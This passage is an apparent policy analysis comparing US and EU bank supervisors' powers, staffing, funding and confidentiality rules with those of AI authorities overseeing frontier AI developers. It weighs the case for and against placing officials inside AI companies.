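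Suppose an American examiner doubts a bank's claim that few of its office loans will go bad. In a single day, the examiner can ask for the loan files and question the person who built the bank's forecasting model, without a formal decision or any sign that the bank has broken a rule. The EU official who doubted the pathogen test would have to request the files in writing and wait weeks for them, and couldn't insist on meeting the person who designed the test.

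### Looser supervision in the United States since 2025

American supervisors have begun to use these powers more sparingly. In principles published in November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen examiners' focus without narrowing it.

The instructions became more specific in April, when Guynn and Williams (2026) told staff in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* that they should normally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, instead of repeating the check themselves. Examiners generally need evidence of a significant probability of significant financial harm to issue a formal warning about a bank's safety. The Fed no longer conducts "horizontal reviews", which examine the same question at several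 banks, at the largest banks unless a senior official decides that a particular review is worth its costs.

The OCC and FDIC finalised rules with a similar focus on 27 August 2026. The rules also limit "lookbacks", or reviews of past conduct, according to Sanneh (2026), *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Congress raised the asset limit for smaller banks' 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to the OCC's *Agencies Reduce Regulatory Burden for Community Banks* (2026).

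The Fed also planned to cut its supervision division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, Banking Dive reported. The cuts apply to the division in Washington, not to the regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of the Fed's examiners. Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, warned that weak supervision has often come before financial instability, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). In Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*, FDIC chairman Travis Hill defends his agency's new rule as a way to focus oversight without weakening it.

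Examiners still have a legal right to see a large bank's records after these changes, but the changes affect the comparison with AI, especially the decision on horizontal reviews. An official who can examine several companies can notice that one tests far less thoroughly than the rest, which no company could find out alone.

### The same powers over AI developers

The table shows which of a bank supervisor's powers the AI authorities have over frontier developers. "Conditional" means the authority needs a particular ground to use the power, or the power covers only part of what the company does. "Voluntary" means developers cooperate by agreement. The two state columns include the powers of the attorneys general, and New York's entries describe the powers available once its law takes effect in January 2027.

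| Power of a bank supervisor | AI Office | California | New York | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reports of serious incidents | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Regular reports in a standard form | Voluntary | Conditional | Conditional | Absent | Absent |
| Internal documents of its choice | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Questioning staff | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Voluntary | Voluntary |
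| Inspecting premises | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Testing the company's models | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Routine examinations without any suspicion | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Ordering a review by outside experts | Conditional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A permanent team at each large company | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

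Incident reports are the only item that any of the five can require without conditions, and even there the definitions exclude a great deal.

The AI Office's power to require documents looks much like the ECB's, since both laws refer to information that is "necessary". But the ECB's task is to supervise the whole bank, so almost anything about how the bank works will qualify. The AI Office has to connect its questions to a provider's duties under the AI Act, which is easy when it asks about a safety test and difficult when it asks about a model that only the company's own staff use.

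California's quarterly summary resembles a Call Report only in its timing. Banks fill in the same lines, but developers could send summaries that have nothing in common. New York's office could change the state's entry to "present" without new legislation by writing a rule with a standard form.

The attorneys general of California and New York can compel an engineer to testify about a dangerous model once they have opened an investigation. The AI Office can question staff only when it inspects a product such as a chatbot, even though it has specialists who would understand the answers.

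UK AISI and CAISI are the only bodies that regularly examine models without first suspecting a problem, as bank examiners do with banks. But a developer, unlike a bank, can postpone its examination because a rival is about to launch a product.

The European Commission can appoint outside experts, as a British bank supervisor can under section 166, but only to evaluate a model, and the Commission pays. In the United States, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place a month later (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could still find out a lot, but a company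 that hires its own auditor can normally decide what the auditor investigates, a decision that section 166 leaves to the supervisor.

### Staff, money and skill

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety (latest reported figure) | EU budget; a €9 million tender for help with systemic risks (2025) |
| Cal OES | No published figure for frontier AI | No published figure for frontier AI |
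| New York's new office | No published figure | No published figure |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) |
| CAISI | No published figure | Up to $10 million (2024, under its earlier name) |
| OCC | About 3,500, most of them examiners (2024) | More than $1 billion a year, mainly from fees on banks (2024) |
| ECB banking supervision | Joint teams with national supervisors | About €650 million, from fees on banks (2023) |

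Staff totals exaggerate the difference, because the OCC supervises about a thousand banks and there are far fewer frontier developers. Staff per company is a better comparison. If 15 companies had systemic-risk models, the AI Office would have fewer than three safety staff for each, while the OCC had about 65 people at JPMorgan.

METR's study of Anthropic suggests what a smaller team could achieve. It took about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks to examine one question at one company:

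2.5 people × 11 weeks × 5 days ≈ 138 working days

Repeating this at 15 companies once a year would take about 2,070 working days, or between nine and ten full-time people each working 220 days a year. The AI Office could find ten people, but they would be a quarter of its safety staff, and the rest would still have to read the Model Reports, follow up incidents, manage contractors and prepare any fines. The Office would also need companies to cooperate as fully as Anthropic did for most of METR's study.

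Bank supervision is easier to fund because the banks pay for it. The ECB's annual charges average a little under €6 million for each of 110 banks. Charging 15 AI developers the same amount would raise almost €90 million a year, about 30 times what the AI Office's tender provides annually if its €9 million lasts three years. The charge would be 0.03% of turnover for the provider in the earlier examples, which has a turnover of €20 billion. The AI Act contains no such fee, although the EU charges very large online platforms a supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act.

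UK AISI has the most technical skill. It has recruited researchers from leading developers, and its tests of models' hacking ability have kept up with models that improve every few months. CAISI can call on specialists from other agencies. Cal OES appears to have the least expertise, though it has begun to hire people who study frontier AI.

All these bodies compete with developers for staff. The U.S. Code lets the OCC set pay outside the ordinary federal scales, and the OCC tries to match what the other banking agencies pay. CAISI, as part of NIST, largely lacks this freedom. Even the OCC's pay would not draw many engineers away from a frontier developer. A bank examiner can also use most of what they learn for decades, while a method of testing AI models may be out of date within a year.

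### Keeping secrets and sharing them

A company will be more open with officials if it trusts them to keep its secrets, but the information is more useful if they can share it with other officials who need it. Bank supervisors have had a long time to work out how to do both.

Examination reports, ratings and letters between a US bank and its examiners are "confidential supervisory information". They belong to the agency, so a bank can't publish its own rating, and federal public-records law exempts them from disclosure. The rules have been strict enough to interfere with ordinary business. In the summer of 2026 the FDIC and OCC proposed to let banks make some disclosures without asking permission first, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026).

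Government agencies share information about banks quite freely. The U.S. Code directs federal agencies to use each other's examination reports, and those of state supervisors, to avoid duplicate requests. By contrast, the summaries that AI developers give California under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests and may not even reach the state's Attorney General.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it. The deletion rule reduces the damage from a leak, but it could also leave the AI Office without old records to compare with new ones. Bank examiners have an advantage partly because they keep old reports, which show how a bank's account of itself has changed. The Office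 should be able to justify keeping old Model Reports for the same reason, though a company might disagree.

Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Exchanges with the US could help a great deal, because most frontier developers are American. But neither the Commission nor CAISI appears to have announced an arrangement for sharing developers' files, and CAISI may not count as a regulator.

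UK AISI and CAISI rely on their agreements with developers, and most of the secrecy terms in those agreements are not public. Freedom-of-information laws in both countries have exemptions for confidential business information, so the agreements matter more for what officials can share with each other. If UK AISI found that a model could coach a novice through making a pathogen, its promises to the company might prevent it from telling the AI Office directly. The Office might then have to wait for the company's Model Report.

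Secrecy has limits in banking too. The British regulator at first published only a summary of the review of Royal Bank of Scotland, but a House of Commons committee published the full report in 2018.

Banks also have better protection when they show officials their lawyers' advice. In most US courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to one agency can no longer withhold it from people who sue the company. But under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives such a document to its supervisor keeps its privilege against everyone else. No equivalent rule covers what AI developers show CAISI or Cal OES. Since lawyers often direct the investigation after a serious incident, the most honest account of what went wrong may be in a privileged document that the company has good reason not to share.

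EU law protects fewer communications with lawyers than American law does. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that communications with a company's in-house lawyers are not privileged in EU competition investigations. If the courts apply that rule to the AI Act, the AI Office could demand some documents that an American court would protect.

### Missing, delayed and understaffed powers

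Some of the powers in the table don't exist in any form. Cal OES can't require the assessment behind a summary, UK AISI can't require access to the next model, and no authority can station officials at a developer without its consent. Only legislation can change this. More staff would make little difference, because new engineers at Cal OES, for example, would still have only the two-sentence summaries to read.

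Other powers apply only under certain conditions. The AI Office can test a model for compliance only after the company's documents have proved insufficient, and an attorney general needs an authorised investigation before sending a subpoena. These conditions protect companies from speculative searches, but officials often need inside information to meet them. A developer that hides a bad test result well may therefore never give officials a reason to ask about it. Bank law avoids this problem by requiring regular examinations, so even a bank that hides its losses well is examined every year.

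A legislature could shorten the delay without giving officials deeper access. For example, the EU could let the AI Office evaluate every model above a certain capability once, without first having to find problems in the documents. The implementing rules already settle how evaluators get access and who may do the work, so this would be a relatively small change.

The AI Office also has too few staff to use some of its powers often. It could ask every provider of a systemic-risk model for its complete test results, but staff would have to read them, and if nobody follows up, companies learn that they can answer carelessly. New York may soon have the same problem, and more funding would help with it faster than new legislation would.

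For most authorities, one of these problems dominates. California and Britain mainly lack legal powers. Britain's institute has the skill but no right of access. The AI Office has broad powers, but the conditions for using them slow it down, and it has too few people to use them on every company. CAISI is the weakest of the five because it has no statutory powers and the administration can also tell it not to publish.

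### Whether banks are a fair comparison

Bank supervisors have some advantages that no legislature could quickly give to an AI authority. Banks keep standard accounts, and decades of negotiation have produced agreed measures of risk. The best known is the capital ratio, which compares the owners' money in a bank with its assets after adjusting them for how risky they are:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

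A bank with $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 8%. The rules set a minimum ratio, so an examiner knows when to act. Nobody can measure an AI developer against a minimum in this way. A model's score of 60% on a pathogen test might be alarming or harmless, depending on the questions, the tools the model had and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities.

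Governments also have a special reason to watch banks because they insure deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to check whether their bank is sound, and the insurance fund pays if the bank fails. An insurer normally gets to inspect what it insures. A bank also needs a licence to operate and its supervisors' approval for many mergers, so it has good reason to answer informal questions helpfully. A developer needs no licence to train or release a model in the EU, Britain or the United States.

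These differences weaken the comparison only partly, because deposit insurance is just one reason for officials to watch a company closely. The US government does not insure meat, but its inspectors work inside slaughterhouses because bad meat can sicken people who had no way to check it. The same argument applies to a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

The lack of standard measures is also partly a result of the lack of supervision. Banks report in the same tables because officials required them to, found that banks interpreted the headings differently, and tightened the definitions. If an authority required every AI developer to report the same ten results each quarter, the reports would be hard to compare at first but would probably be much better by the tenth quarter.

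Established measures of a bank's health can also mislead. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its capital ratios were comfortably above the minimum. But at the end of 2022 it had about $15 billion of losses on bonds, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity, which accounting rules did not require it to deduct from its capital. The bank published the figure in the notes to its accounts.

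The pace of change is a better reason not to copy bank supervision closely. A yearly examination suits a business whose loans last for years, but a developer might train, use and replace two models between visits. Some of a developer's secrets are also more dangerous if stolen, because stolen loan files harm a bank's customers, while stolen model weights could put many other people at risk. Officials should therefore be able to ask developers for about as much as they can ask banks, but bank supervision is a poor guide to how often they should visit or what they should take away.

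### The case for closer access

Officials with continuing access would not have to wait for a company to decide something was worth reporting. METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report only because Anthropic chose to share both. A supervisor with a bank examiner's rights would routinely have read the private version, and could have asked other developers how much AI was speeding up their research.

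Continuing access would also make small questions easier to ask. Under Article 91, an official who doesn't understand a chart has to decide whether it is worth a formal request, while an examiner working on site can ask the person who made it. A company that knows its examiners will read the full assessment also has less reason to polish the summary.

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

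### The case against it

Cost is the least convincing objection to resident officials at the largest companies. Five officials at each of 15 developers, at €150,000 a year each including overheads, would cost about €11 million a year, or a fee of €750,000 per company. A developer would also lose some of its engineers' time, which may be worth more than the fee. Together, these could burden a company with a few dozen employees, so any such scheme should probably exempt small developers or require fewer visits to them.

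Leaks are a more serious problem. In 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). In July 2026 the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC agreed on new precautions, under which a bank identifies which requested material it considers highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and detailed security test results as examples.

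The OCC (2026) says the agencies will then consider ways to collect and store less of this material, such as reviewing it on site. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies will also tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromises their data. AI authorities could review material on site from the start, since officials rarely need their own copy of a model's weights or of a full risk assessment. But on-site review doesn't stop officials from disclosing what they learn, and the insights that speed up AI research are small enough to remember.

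Officials who work closely with a company can also come to depend on it. They hear its explanations every day and may hope to work there later. For banks, the U.S. Code deals with part of this problem by barring a senior examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a bank from taking a paid job there for a year after leaving the agency. An examiner who breaks this rule can face an industry ban of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

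A similar rule for AI would cause more difficulty because so few people know the subject well. The credits of *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, illustrate how these people move between jobs. Since finishing work on the report, one of its writers has moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an authority might struggle to recruit if it barred its staff from working for developers for a year. Without that bar, its evaluators might be reluctant to annoy a future employer.

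Close access doesn't guarantee that officials will notice trouble or act on it in time. In 2012, traders at JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on complex bets while the OCC had 65 examiners at the bank. Senate investigators later found that the bank had left the losing portfolio out of some of its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC hadn't noticed when certain regular reports stopped arriving. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners did find many of the problems. According to the Fed's own review, the bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and its supervisors hadn't forced it to act on them quickly enough.

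The public might also trust a model more because officials work in the developer's offices, even if those officials haven't tested it. That misplaced trust would not justify the company's loss of privacy. Supervisors can guard against both dependence and misplaced trust by rotating their staff and by having people who don't work with a company compare its results with its rivals'. Both precautions require more staff than any of the AI authorities can now spare, except perhaps UK AISI, which has no right to place staff in a developer's offices.
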